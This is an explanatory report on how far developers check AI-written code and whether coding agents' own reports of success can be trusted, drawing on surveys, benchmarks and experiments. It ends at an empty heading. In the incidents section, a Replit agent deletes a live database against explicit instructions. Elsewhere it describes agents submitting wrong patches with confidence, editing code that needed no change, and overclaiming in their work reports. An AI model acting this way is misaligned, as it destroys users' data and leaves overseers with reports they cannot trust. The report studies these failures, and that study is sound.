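# Trust in unverified AI-written code and in AI systems' assessments of their own work

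## What it means to trust, check and audit AI-written code

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a code base, edits files and runs commands over many steps to carry out a request in ordinary language. Such agents, and simpler AI tools that complete a line or a function, now write a large share of new software. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated about three quarters of its new code, which its engineers then reviewed. A tool that completes a line leaves the testing and judging to the programmer, whereas an agent can write and run tests for its own code, then report what it did and what now works. Whoever receives the work must decide whether to accept it as it stands, which depends on whether the code is right and whether the agent's statement that it is right is any reason to believe it.

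### How a coding agent works

An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that turns some of the model's text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools that the model may call, a description of its permissions and working directory, and the user's request. The model's reply is either a tool call, such as a command that prints a file, or a message to the user. The harness runs any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model replies with a message instead. One request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

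Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for a rival agent, divides the same cycle into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Asked to fix failing tests, Claude Code might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The model chooses each step based on the last one rather than following a fixed script.

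When the agent finishes, the user has up to three things: a patch (the set of changes to the code), self-tests (tests the agent wrote or chose and ran on its own code), and a work report (the closing message). Bolin says the edited code is often the main output, but notes that every turn ends with a message such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for". This message also signals the loop to stop. No step in the basic cycle compares the message with the files.

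The model also decides when to stop. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude ends an ordinary turn when it judges the task complete and "hands back something it believes works", which the user then checks by hand. Users can make this stricter by stating a finishing condition, which a second model checks each time the agent tries to stop. Anthropic recommends conditions that a machine can count, such as the number of tests passed. If the agent wrote those tests, though, anything it misunderstood will also be built into the condition.

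The main difficulty with the three deliverables is that one model produces them all, so a single misreading of the request can shape the code, the choice of test and the report. A check is independent if its errors have different causes from the errors in the work. Anthropic advises using a second agent for code review, arguing that a reviewer with fresh context is less biased. Fresh context removes one shared cause of error, the first agent's reasoning, but a second copy of the same model may still share others, such as a tendency to misread certain kinds of request.

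Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine, so the user can check the model's work report against a record of its actions. When a conversation outgrows the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once), Claude Code replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic warns that this may lose detailed early instructions. After a long task, the model may therefore be writing its report from a summary of its own work.

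### The refund example

The discussion from here on uses an invented example. A shop asks a coding agent to ensure that a refund never exceeds what the customer paid. The agent finds the function that issues refunds and adds a check that rejects any request for more than the original payment. It writes one test, in which a customer who paid £100 asks for £120, and the program rejects the request as expected. The agent then reports that the task is done.

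A customer who paid £100 asks for £70 back, and a week later asks for another £60. Each request is for less than £100, so the program grants both, and the shop refunds £130 in total.

Write *P* for the payment and *r*₁, *r*₂, … *r*ₙ for the refunds on it. The agent's code enforces

*r*ₖ ≤ *P* for each refund taken singly,

while the shop wanted

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ ≤ *P*.

To enforce the second rule, the program must look up the earlier refunds and allow only what remains, which is £30 for the second request. Under the first rule, *n* refunds can add up to *n* times the payment, so the loss has no limit. Both rules give the same result for a customer's first refund, when there are no earlier refunds to count, so a test with a single refund of any amount can't distinguish them.

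### Specification, oracle and the kinds of check

A specification states what software must do, in ordinary or formal language. The shop's specification was a single sentence that can be read two ways, so the mistake could be the agent's or the shop's. The sentence could limit each refund separately, as the code does, or limit the total refunded on one payment, which is surely what a shopkeeper means.

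Verification means checking whether software meets its specification, while validation means checking whether the specification is what people wanted. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm phrased these as "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?", and NASA's software engineering handbook likewise treats validation as checking whether a project has defined the right behaviours. The shop loses the same £30 however its sentence is read, but the reading determines what has to be fixed. On the narrow reading, the refund code passes verification but the sentence fails validation, so the shop has to rewrite its request. On the wide reading, the sentence was adequate but the code fails verification, so the agent has to rewrite the code.

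Work with agents makes this ambiguity common. Anthropic advises users to delegate as they would to a capable colleague, giving context and direction and leaving the details to Claude. Part of the specification then exists nowhere except in the model's interpretation of a short request. (Anthropic's phrase "verify results" is also looser than verification in the sense just given: it covers any running of tests, including tests that rest on the same interpretation.)

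To judge an output, a tester needs an oracle, which is whatever determines whether the output is right. William Howden's 1981 definition, reproduced on the software-testing site DevelopSense, requires an *external* mechanism, which can be a table, a hand calculation, a simulation or an informal description of the design. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the "test oracle problem" as the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect for a given input. They note that without an automated oracle, a person has to decide whether the behaviour is correct.

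Oracles can be wrong. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, distinguishes a miss, where the tester believes that a faulty program has passed, from a false alarm, where the tester believes that a sound one has failed. The agent's one test correctly expected a £120 refund on a £100 payment to fail. But if the agent had then tried £70 followed by £60, using its own reading of the request as the oracle, it would have expected both refunds to succeed. It would have recorded a pass for a faulty program, which is a miss, and further tests against the same oracle would only have added more passes.

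People have four main ways of checking software, and they answer different questions.

| Check | Question it answers | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Does the program behave correctly on the inputs that somebody tried? | Yes for £120; no for £70 followed by £60, if the tester adds up the refunds |
| Review | Does a reader of the code find anything wrong with it? | Only if the reader notices that the code never looks up earlier refunds |
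| Proof | Does the code meet a formal specification in every case that the specification covers? | A proof of the single-refund rule would succeed; a proof of the rule on totals would not |
| Audit | Does someone with access to the evidence find that the work meets stated criteria? | An auditor with the payment records could report every payment on which refunds exceed the sale |

A proof can be valid but prove the wrong rule, in which case the customer would still leave with £130. Unlike the other checks, an audit can cover those checks and the work report as well as the code. But it needs criteria set in advance and ends in a finding that others can read, so a developer who scrolls through the agent's log out of curiosity is not doing an audit.

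### Vibe coding

Some people skip most of this. On 2 February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, described in a post what he called vibe coding, in which the programmer talks to an AI tool and tries to "forget that the code even exists". He accepted every change without reading the diffs (line-by-line displays of changes), pasted error messages back in without comment, and asked for random changes when a bug would not go away. He thought this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

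Within weeks of the term's appearance, Willison (2025), in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, objected that people were applying it to any programming with AI help. He defines vibe coding as building software with a language model without reviewing the code it writes, a more useful definition that this report uses from here on. In his view, a programmer who reviews the model's code, tests it thoroughly and can explain it to somebody else is simply developing software. A year later, Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, found people still using the label for everything from a weekend hack to disciplined work under human oversight. Karpathy has since coined the term "agentic engineering" for the supervised kind, which Gutowska (2026), in *What is agentic engineering?*, explains as using engineering expertise to direct and oversee agents.

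Vibe coding in the strict sense still includes some checking. Karpathy ran the program and looked at what happened, so he was the oracle for the cases he tried. The shop's owner could likewise test the refund page with one refund that is too large and be satisfied with the result.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust here means the expectation that a system's output is good enough for its purpose. A system is trustworthy if its output actually is good enough, and dependably so. Reliance means acting on the output, whether or not one trusts it. The distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour follows *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with autopilots, industrial controllers and other machines. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and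 the intention leads to action if circumstances permit.

Philosophers usually define trust more strictly than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* takes trust between people as the model, and in many of the theories it surveys, trust differs from mere reliance because it can be betrayed. An alarm clock that breaks disappoints its owner but cannot betray him. By that standard, much of what programmers call trust in an agent is reliance plus an estimate of how often the agent works. That is enough for deciding when to accept code, but two points from the philosophical discussion still apply. First, we normally trust someone to do a particular thing, so confidence in an agent's page layouts is no reason for confidence in its handling of money. Second, past some threshold, more monitoring means less trust. For example, a shop that adds up the refunds on every payment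 each night has little need to trust the refund code.

People's trust in a system, its trustworthiness and their reliance on it do not always match. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew kept trusting its automated navigation system after it malfunctioned. They did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits. Trust does not guarantee reliance either, since an operator may trust an automated system and mean to use it but have no time to engage it.

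Willison relies on AI-written code without having settled whether to trust it. In March 2025, his rule was to commit only production code he could explain to somebody else. Willison (2026) admits in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* that by May 2026 he had stopped reviewing every line that agents wrote, even for production, and was asking himself whether that was responsible. He compares this to using another team's image-resizing service without reading its source. He still uses the code, though the comparison bothers him because Claude Code, unlike a human team, has no reputation to protect and cannot be held accountable for what it built.

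### Whether the code is right, and whether the agent's word is evidence

A hundred commits (saved sets of changes), a good introductory document and automated tests used to suggest to programmers that somebody had taken care over a project. Willison can now produce all of that in half an hour, and says he cannot tell by looking, even in his own projects, whether the result is as good as careful work. He wants to know instead whether anybody has used the software for a while.

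The same problem affects an agent's report that a task is done, which is evidence of correct code only to the extent that the agent is less likely to write it when the code is wrong. Suppose 90% of an agent's patches are correct, so a reader's starting estimate that any given patch is correct is 90%. If the agent reports "done" after every task, the report should leave that estimate unchanged. If it reports "done" after every correct patch but only a third of the faulty ones, the report should raise the estimate to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × ⅓), or about 96%. An agent that usually writes correct code can therefore still give uninformative reports. How much a report adds to the starting estimate depends on the agent's self-assessment (its judgement of its own work), particularly its calibration (whether its stated probabilities match how often it succeeds) and discrimination (whether it gives successes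 higher scores than failures).

Conversely, a report can be valuable even when the code is wrong. If the agent had written that it compared each refund with the payment separately and had not tried repeated refunds, the shop would have had the same faulty patch, but also a clear pointer to the fault.

The agent's statement was mistaken, but it did not misdescribe what the agent had done. The agent had added a check, and its one test had passed, so comparing the report with the log would have revealed no contradiction and would not have caught the £130. That comparison catches overclaims, which are statements in a work report that the agent's own record of actions contradicts. If the agent had claimed to have tested repeated refunds, for example, the log would have shown that it had not.

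## How people decide whether to check AI-written code

Some large software companies report that AI systems now write most of their new code. Google puts the share at about three quarters. Anthropic stated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged (accepted into its shared code base) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Uber attributed more than 70% of its change requests to agents in August 2026, according to Libnanews' *Developers*. These are the companies' own counts, and Google and Anthropic sell the tools they are counting. Uber's figure is also not a share of code, because a change request can hold one line or a thousand.

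Individual developers report a similar shift. *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026) reports a survey of 7,258 web developers, who estimated that AI generated 56% of their code on average, up from 28% a year earlier. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. Of these, 90% used coding agents at work every week and 68% used them every day, according to @IT's *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地 プロフェッショナル開発者1万5000人に聞いた*.

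Session logs are better evidence than estimates because they show who wrote each line. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 agent sessions from more than 700 public code repositories, whose developers had installed a tool that records sessions and attributes each committed line to a person or an agent. The agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code in 41.1% of the sessions, and the person wrote all of it in 25.0%. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. The developers volunteered to have their sessions logged, so they are probably keener on agents than most developers.

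Baumann and colleagues call the 41.1% "vibe coding", but their label depends on who wrote the code, while the definition above depends on whether anybody reviewed it. Many of these users were paying attention. In 36.7% of the sessions they acted as what the study calls expert nitpickers, who correct the agent's output meticulously without changing the goal. They also committed only 65.0% of the lines the agent wrote. That is more than the 55.9% in sessions where person and agent shared the writing, which could mean that the agent's code suited them better or that they checked it less closely. Across all sessions, users objected to the agent's output in 45.7% of turns. However, an objection can be a failure report from somebody who has only run the program. These figures therefore show that users reject a lot of the agent's output, but they don't measure how much of the code users read.

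### What developers say about checking

*The AI trust gap*, by Okuneva, is Sonar's own account of its survey of over 1,100 developers who had used AI at work in the past year. Sonar sells tools for checking code. Although 96% of respondents did not fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, only 48% said they always checked it before committing. In the same survey, 38% said that reviewing AI code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's, and 61% agreed that AI often produces code that "looks correct but isn't reliable". Okuneva concludes that teams may be becoming less vigilant.

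Others often drop the word "always" when they repeat this result. ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* states in its headline that nearly half of developers don't check AI-generated code, and that 38% say this is because it takes longer. But the 52% who do not always check include people who check nine patches in ten as well as people who check none, and the 38% were comparing the effort of two kinds of review rather than giving a reason for skipping one. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports from the same survey that 95% of developers spend some time reviewing or correcting AI code, so very few never look at it.

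Sonar has a commercial interest in finding that developers check too little. It acknowledges in *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* (2026) that it recruited partly from its own user community, and people who use a code-checking product may check more than others. Developers also have a reason to overstate how often they check, because they know they are supposed to. Both effects would make the true figure for developers in general lower than 48%. The 96% figure is weak evidence of distrust, because a developer who expected one patch in a thousand to be wrong could truthfully say they don't fully trust the code.

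A larger and newer survey by Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked about trust more carefully. It received 30,903 responses between June and August 2026, and 14,304 people answered its question on how far they trust AI output at work.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
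| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust, gets 87%, and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before. The comparison seems unreliable because the 2025 survey asked a different question, whether people trusted the accuracy of AI output. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* put the share who did at 33%, and ITPro's *84% of software developers are now using AI* put the share who did not at 46%. A developer who checks every line could well have answered "no" in 2025 and "when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing her mind. The respondents are also volunteers, and frequent visitors to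 the site are more likely to see the survey, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026).

The 48.0% who trust what they can easily verify also did not say that they verify it. An easy check is not always adequate, since the shop's faulty refund patch would have passed the obvious test.

### When partial checking makes sense

Commentators usually read Sonar's figures as a contradiction, in which people distrust the code but commit it anyway. Whether it is one depends on what a check costs and what it prevents. Write *p* for the chance that a patch is faulty, *L* for the loss if the fault gets through, *d* for the chance that a check finds the fault, and *c* for the cost of the check. Leaving aside the cost of the repair, the check is worth making when

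*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the shop's developer expects 10% of the agent's patches to be faulty, and a careful reading costs £20 of her time and finds half of all faults. Reading a patch is then worthwhile only if a fault in it would cost more than £400. A fault in a patch that changes a button's colour would cost less than that, and a fault in one that issues refunds would cost much more. She should therefore read the refund patch and accept the button patch unread, even though she trusts the two equally little. She would then be among both the 96% and the 52% without being irrational.

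However, this defence assumes that she can estimate the quantities before she has read the code. The shop's request sounds like a small change, and if she treats it as a minor fix, she will set *L* far too low. If the 61% are right about code that looks correct, she can't judge *p* well from appearance. And *d* depends on the fault as well as on her effort. For the refund error it is zero, however many single refunds she tries. The developer also often bears little of the loss herself. If most of it falls on her employer or its customers, she can follow the formula perfectly in her own interest and still check less than they would want.

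There is some evidence that developers take the stakes into account. In the Sonar survey, as reported by ITPro, 88% use AI for prototypes, 83% for non-critical internal software, 73% for customer-facing applications and 58% for business-critical internal software. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. However, these figures show where developers use AI, not how carefully they check its code. A developer could skim the code for both a prototype and a payment system, so the surveys don't show whether the code that goes unchecked is code where mistakes would do little harm.

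In a JetBrains survey of 28,945 developers, 58% said they needed more time to review AI output and 42% more time to correct or rewrite it, according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026). Of developers with one or two years' experience, 60% thought the AI's solutions were better than their own, compared with 47% of those with 16 years or more. The beginners may be right, since their own code is probably worse, but they are also the least able to spot what is wrong with the AI's.

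### Automation bias and the calibration of trust

People who supervise machines misjudge *p* in a fairly predictable way. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) investigated this long before coding agents existed. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on two related failings. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its failures warrant. Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's advice replace one's own search for information. It leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, where a person follows the machine's advice even though other evidence shows it is wrong.

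The shop's developer would make an error of omission if she never thought about repeated refunds because the agent had not mentioned them. She would make an error of commission if she had a payment record showing £130 refunded on a £100 payment but accepted the patch because the agent reported success.

Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Training and instructions do not reliably prevent automation bias, which occurs in teams as well as in individuals. The role of competing tasks is relevant to coding agents because their users often do something else while the agent works. The findings also suggest that telling users to "always check the code" would not be a reliable remedy.

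A good record can make people more likely to miss faults. In experiments on complacency, people missed more failures when a machine's reliability stayed constant than when it varied, presumably because steady performance gave them no reminder to check. But a good record is weaker evidence than it seems. If 10% of an agent's patches were faulty, there would still be about a one in eight chance that 20 in a row were sound. And a developer who has stopped checking doesn't even know that those 20 were sound, only that nobody has noticed a fault. The refund code, for example, would appear to work until a customer requested the same refund twice.

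Lee and See describe well-founded trust using three properties. *Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and the system's actual capability, so here it describes the person's trust, not the AI system's estimates. *Resolution* is how finely that trust follows differences in capability, and *specificity* is whether it attaches to particular functions and situations or to the system as a whole. A developer who believes that an agent gets 90% of patches right may be right about the average. But if she expects the same rate for page layouts and payments, her trust has low specificity, and she has no basis for choosing which patches to read.

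Much of this research was on operators in cockpits and control rooms, who watch for failures in real time. Programmers can usually take their time reading a patch, so experiments with programmers are needed to find out how much of the research applies to code.

### Experiments with programmers

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) ran an early study, published as *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* They gave 47 participants security-related programming tasks, such as encrypting a string and writing a database query, and let most of them use an assistant built on OpenAI's codex-davinci-002 model. On the encryption task, 67% of participants with the assistant produced a correct solution, compared with 79% of those without it. The assisted group wrote significantly less secure code overall but was more likely to believe its code was secure. Within that group, participants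 who trusted the assistant less and put more effort into their requests wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities.

The assistant in the experiment was far weaker than any current agent and could not run its own code, so the experiment doesn't show how secure AI-written code is today. The sample was also small. The gap between people's confidence and their results may still exist, since it depends at least partly on the people.

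Later work has looked at agents. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 developers use an agent on 33 open issues (reported bugs and requested features) in projects they had contributed to before. The developers resolved about half. Those who worked through an issue in steps, examining and refining the output as they went, succeeded more often than those who handed over the whole issue at once. This is only weak evidence that inspection helps, because the developers chose their own approach and may have chosen it to suit the issue.

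*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 52 mostly junior programmers completed tasks with a Python library that was new to them, then took a quiz. Half were randomly assigned an AI assistant for the tasks. They averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%, with the widest gap on questions about debugging. Programmers who let AI write their code may therefore be less able to check later AI-written code. The quiz covered a single library and came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the difference lasts.

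A trial of working speed by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, compares what people believe about their work with a direct measurement more neatly than any of these studies. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from projects that they knew well. METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. According to METR (2026), the developers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards they believed that AI had made them 20% faster, a gap that Dubach (2026) puts at 39 percentage points. They had been selective about the AI's suggestions, keeping fewer than 44% of them.

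The slowdown finding is out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second study, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took 4% less (interval 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, but that the data are only very weak evidence of its size. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part, so the study missed much of the work on which developers expected AI to help most. Some participants also had trouble reporting their time because they worked on something unrelated while the agent ran.

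The developers in the first trial misjudged how AI affected their speed, and that finding holds whether or not AI still slows anyone down. They had years of experience with their own projects and had just finished the tasks, yet they got the direction of the effect wrong. Correctness is harder to judge than speed, since anyone can look at a clock, but a fault like the one in the refund code stays hidden until a particular input triggers it. That is a reason for caution about Sonar's 48%, and about any developer's assurance that the patches she doesn't check are the safe ones.

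## How often unchecked AI-written code is wrong or insecure

Developers are poor judges of how likely a given patch is to be faulty, but several groups have measured it. Their figures range from under 1% to over 80%, partly because the groups define "faulty" differently.

Some AI-written code doesn't compile, meaning the compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) rejects it. Some compiles but doesn't do what the user asked. Some does what the user asked but also gives an attacker a way in. Some works safely but is so badly written, or fits the project so poorly, that the maintainers (the people who decide what goes into the project) would turn it down. The refund patch compiles, and a maintainer might like its style, but it does the wrong thing. It is also insecure, because a dishonest customer could get the same payment refunded twice.

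### Valid syntax and invented dependencies

Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) reports that 99.9% of AI-written code now has valid syntax. In 2023 the share was about 50%, according to Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026).

Code can have valid syntax and still refer to things that don't exist. Most programs depend on packages that other people publish in numbered versions, and developers often ask an AI system which version to upgrade to. Sonatype, which sells tools for managing such packages, found that 27.8% of 36,870 AI-recommended upgrades named versions that don't exist. This kind of error is usually obvious because the installation fails. An agent that tries the upgrade will see the failure and can look up the right version, so the error rate should be much lower in finished patches than in advice. An invented package name is more dangerous than an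 invented version because an attacker can register the name and publish malicious code under it.

### Submitting a patch and being right

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) counted separately how often agents submitted a patch and how often the patch was right. A patch counted as right if it passed the project's tests. Four models each attempted 50 tasks five times, for a total of 1,000 runs. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Mehta used another 750 runs to test extra instructions.

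| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs whose patch passed | Share of submitted patches that passed | Tasks with five patches, all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 67% | 7 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 71% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

GPT-5 submitted a patch every time, so users could not tell from the fact that it had submitted one whether the patch was right. Gemini submitted least often, but its patches were at least as likely to pass as Claude's. Mehta describes Gemini as failing honestly, by abstaining, but that seems too generous in at least one case. On a bug in the plotting library matplotlib, Gemini repeated the same search commands in all five runs until it reached the 250-step limit.

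Mehta calls the last column *silent semantic failure*, where the agent submits a patch on all five runs and none of them passes. These tasks account for 68% of GPT-5's failed runs and 80% of Llama 4's. In one of them, the astronomy library Astropy was converting a certain kind of data without telling the user, and the fix was to remove the conversion. Claude and GPT-5 both kept the conversion and added a warning on every run. Across all the silent failures, a model's five wrong patches resembled one another far more than patches for unrelated tasks did. Agreement between an agent's runs is therefore not an independent check, because the same misreading can produce all five answers.

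Extra instructions did little to help. GPT-5's success rate went from 44.4% to 46.0% when it was told to state its understanding of the bug before editing, and to 44.0% when it was told to write a failing test first. Mehta also gave the agents ten reports of already-fixed bugs, where the right response was to change nothing. All four models edited the code anyway in most runs.

Mehta's study is small, with one author, one basic harness and one programming language, and its models are no longer the best available. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites a leaderboard score of 96.2% on SWE-bench Verified for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mehta's success rates are no guide to current agents. The leaderboard score isn't a reliable guide to performance on new work, because the bugs and their fixes are public and a model may have seen them in training. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6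 Sol build the server side of web applications from scratch on the BaxBench benchmark, only 57.9% of its solutions passed the functional tests. A developer can't get *p* for her own patches from a leaderboard whose tasks differ from hers.

### Patches that maintainers would not accept

Passing the tests is also a lower standard than most projects apply. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in the same benchmark reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to merge a patch into a project.) The maintainers did not know whether each patch came from a person or an AI.

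Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

The maintainers rejected some patches for style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which would matter little in a weekend project. But they rejected others because they broke other code or did not fix the reported problem, even though they had passed the tests.

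METR does not conclude that agents can't write acceptable patches. Each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch after comments, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. One attempt is the right condition here, since a user who accepts code unchecked gives no comments. A bigger weakness of the study is the age of its models. FrontierCode, a newer benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, scores patches on code quality and on hidden tests, which are made independently of the agent and kept from it. According to LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*, the best score in October 2026 was 54.6, by Claude Opus 5.5. The tasks are the hardest 100 of 150, and the score is a composite, so it doesn't mean that maintainers would accept 54.6% of the patches.

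### Security

The most widely quoted security figure comes from Veracode, a company that sells security testing. Its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports an average security pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models, compared with 55% in the first report a year earlier. The best of the 11 models in the new edition, GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the time, below the 72% of the previous year's leader.

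Veracode tests models on 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four types of flaw. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment describing what the function should do. The function can be written securely or insecurely, and the prompt does not mention security. Veracode then checks the completed code with its own scanner, which looks for known flaws without running the code.

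Results vary widely by type of flaw in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). Models chose a sound encryption algorithm 87% of the time and avoided SQL injection, in which text typed by a user becomes part of a database command, 83% of the time. They avoided cross-site scripting, in which text typed by one user runs as a program in another user's browser, only 15% of the time, and log injection, in which a user can forge entries in the program's records, only 12% of the time. According to Veracode, a model can avoid the first two flaws by recognising a familiar pattern, but to avoid the other two it must follow a piece of data through the program.

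The 56% is therefore not the chance that a piece of AI-written code is insecure. Every task offered an insecure way of doing the job, and a lot of ordinary code, such as code that changes a button's colour, offers none. The average also depends on which flaws Veracode chose. A test with only the two easier flaws would have given about 85%, and a test with only the two harder ones about 14%. (All four rates together average 49%, although the tasks divide equally among the flaws, so the 56% must come from a different set of models or a different weighting.)

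Veracode's pass rate is probably lower than it would be in practice, for two reasons. A scanner can flag a function whose input another part of the program has already made safe. Veracode also tested models on their own rather than agents, which can run their code and revise it. The company has a commercial interest in a low pass rate, and its announcement recommends several of its products as the remedy. Still, the lack of progress on security is harder to dismiss than the low pass rate, since tests with the same tasks and scanner showed a large improvement in syntax.

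An academic benchmark avoids some of these problems and gives worse results. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks based on security flaws that programmers had found and fixed in real Python projects. For each flaw, they took the project's code from before the fix, deleted the feature that contained the flaw, and asked an agent to write the feature again, without mentioning security. They then ran two sets of human-written tests, one to check whether the feature worked and one to check whether the flaw had returned.

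SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, the agent that most often produced working features, did so in 57.0% of tasks, but its code was both working and secure in only 11.8% of tasks. About four in five of its working features were therefore insecure. One task was to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a framework for building websites. The agent's version gave the right answers, but returned immediately when an account had no usable password. An attacker could work out which usernames existed by timing the responses. Testing whether the right password lets the right person in would not reveal this flaw.

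Newer agents do better, though mostly at making features work. Endor Labs, which also sells security tools, runs an extended version of the benchmark with 200 tasks. The table shows some results from the company's *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026), with the last column calculated from the two before it.

| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
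| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 36% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |

Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* reports an uncertainty of two to three percentage points for these scores, so the improvement from 7.8% to 24.0% is real. Cursor produced working features equally often with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, but its code was secure twice as often with GPT-5.5. A user who checked only whether the features worked could not have seen this difference. The newest entries are from May 2026 and predate GPT-5.6 Sol.

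Asking for secure code helps only a little. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent exactly which type of flaw to avoid, the share of features that were both working and secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%. When the agent had to work out the likely flaws for itself, that share rose to 14.5%, but the share of features that worked, secure or not, fell from 57.0% to 50.0%.

Training may do more to improve security. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Sol with Qwen 3.5 35B, a smaller model that writes less secure code, on tasks where both produced working code. The smaller model was less than half as likely to plan and test for security risks that the request didn't mention. They then trained the smaller model on examples of such planning and testing. Their best method raised its share of working and secure solutions from 7.7% to 19.2% on 78 SusVibes tasks involving types of flaw absent from the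 training data. The poor results therefore partly reflect what developers have trained models to do, though the trained model still failed to produce working and secure code on about four tasks in five.

### Two incidents

These rates don't measure how much harm a fault does once it gets through. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from the programming platform Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, called this unacceptable, and promised to separate development databases from live ones. Lemkin restored the data. Reading patches more carefully would not have helped him, because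 the agent changed the live data directly, without first producing a patch he could read.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is closer to what SusVibes measures. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he had not written any of its code. Within days, the security company Wiz found that outsiders could read and alter the site's database, which exposed about 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of hearing from Wiz. Until then, the site had worked well enough to attract a large audience despite being insecure.

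These cases show that the harm can be serious, but not how often it happens, because nobody reports the unread patches that caused no trouble.

### What human programmers score

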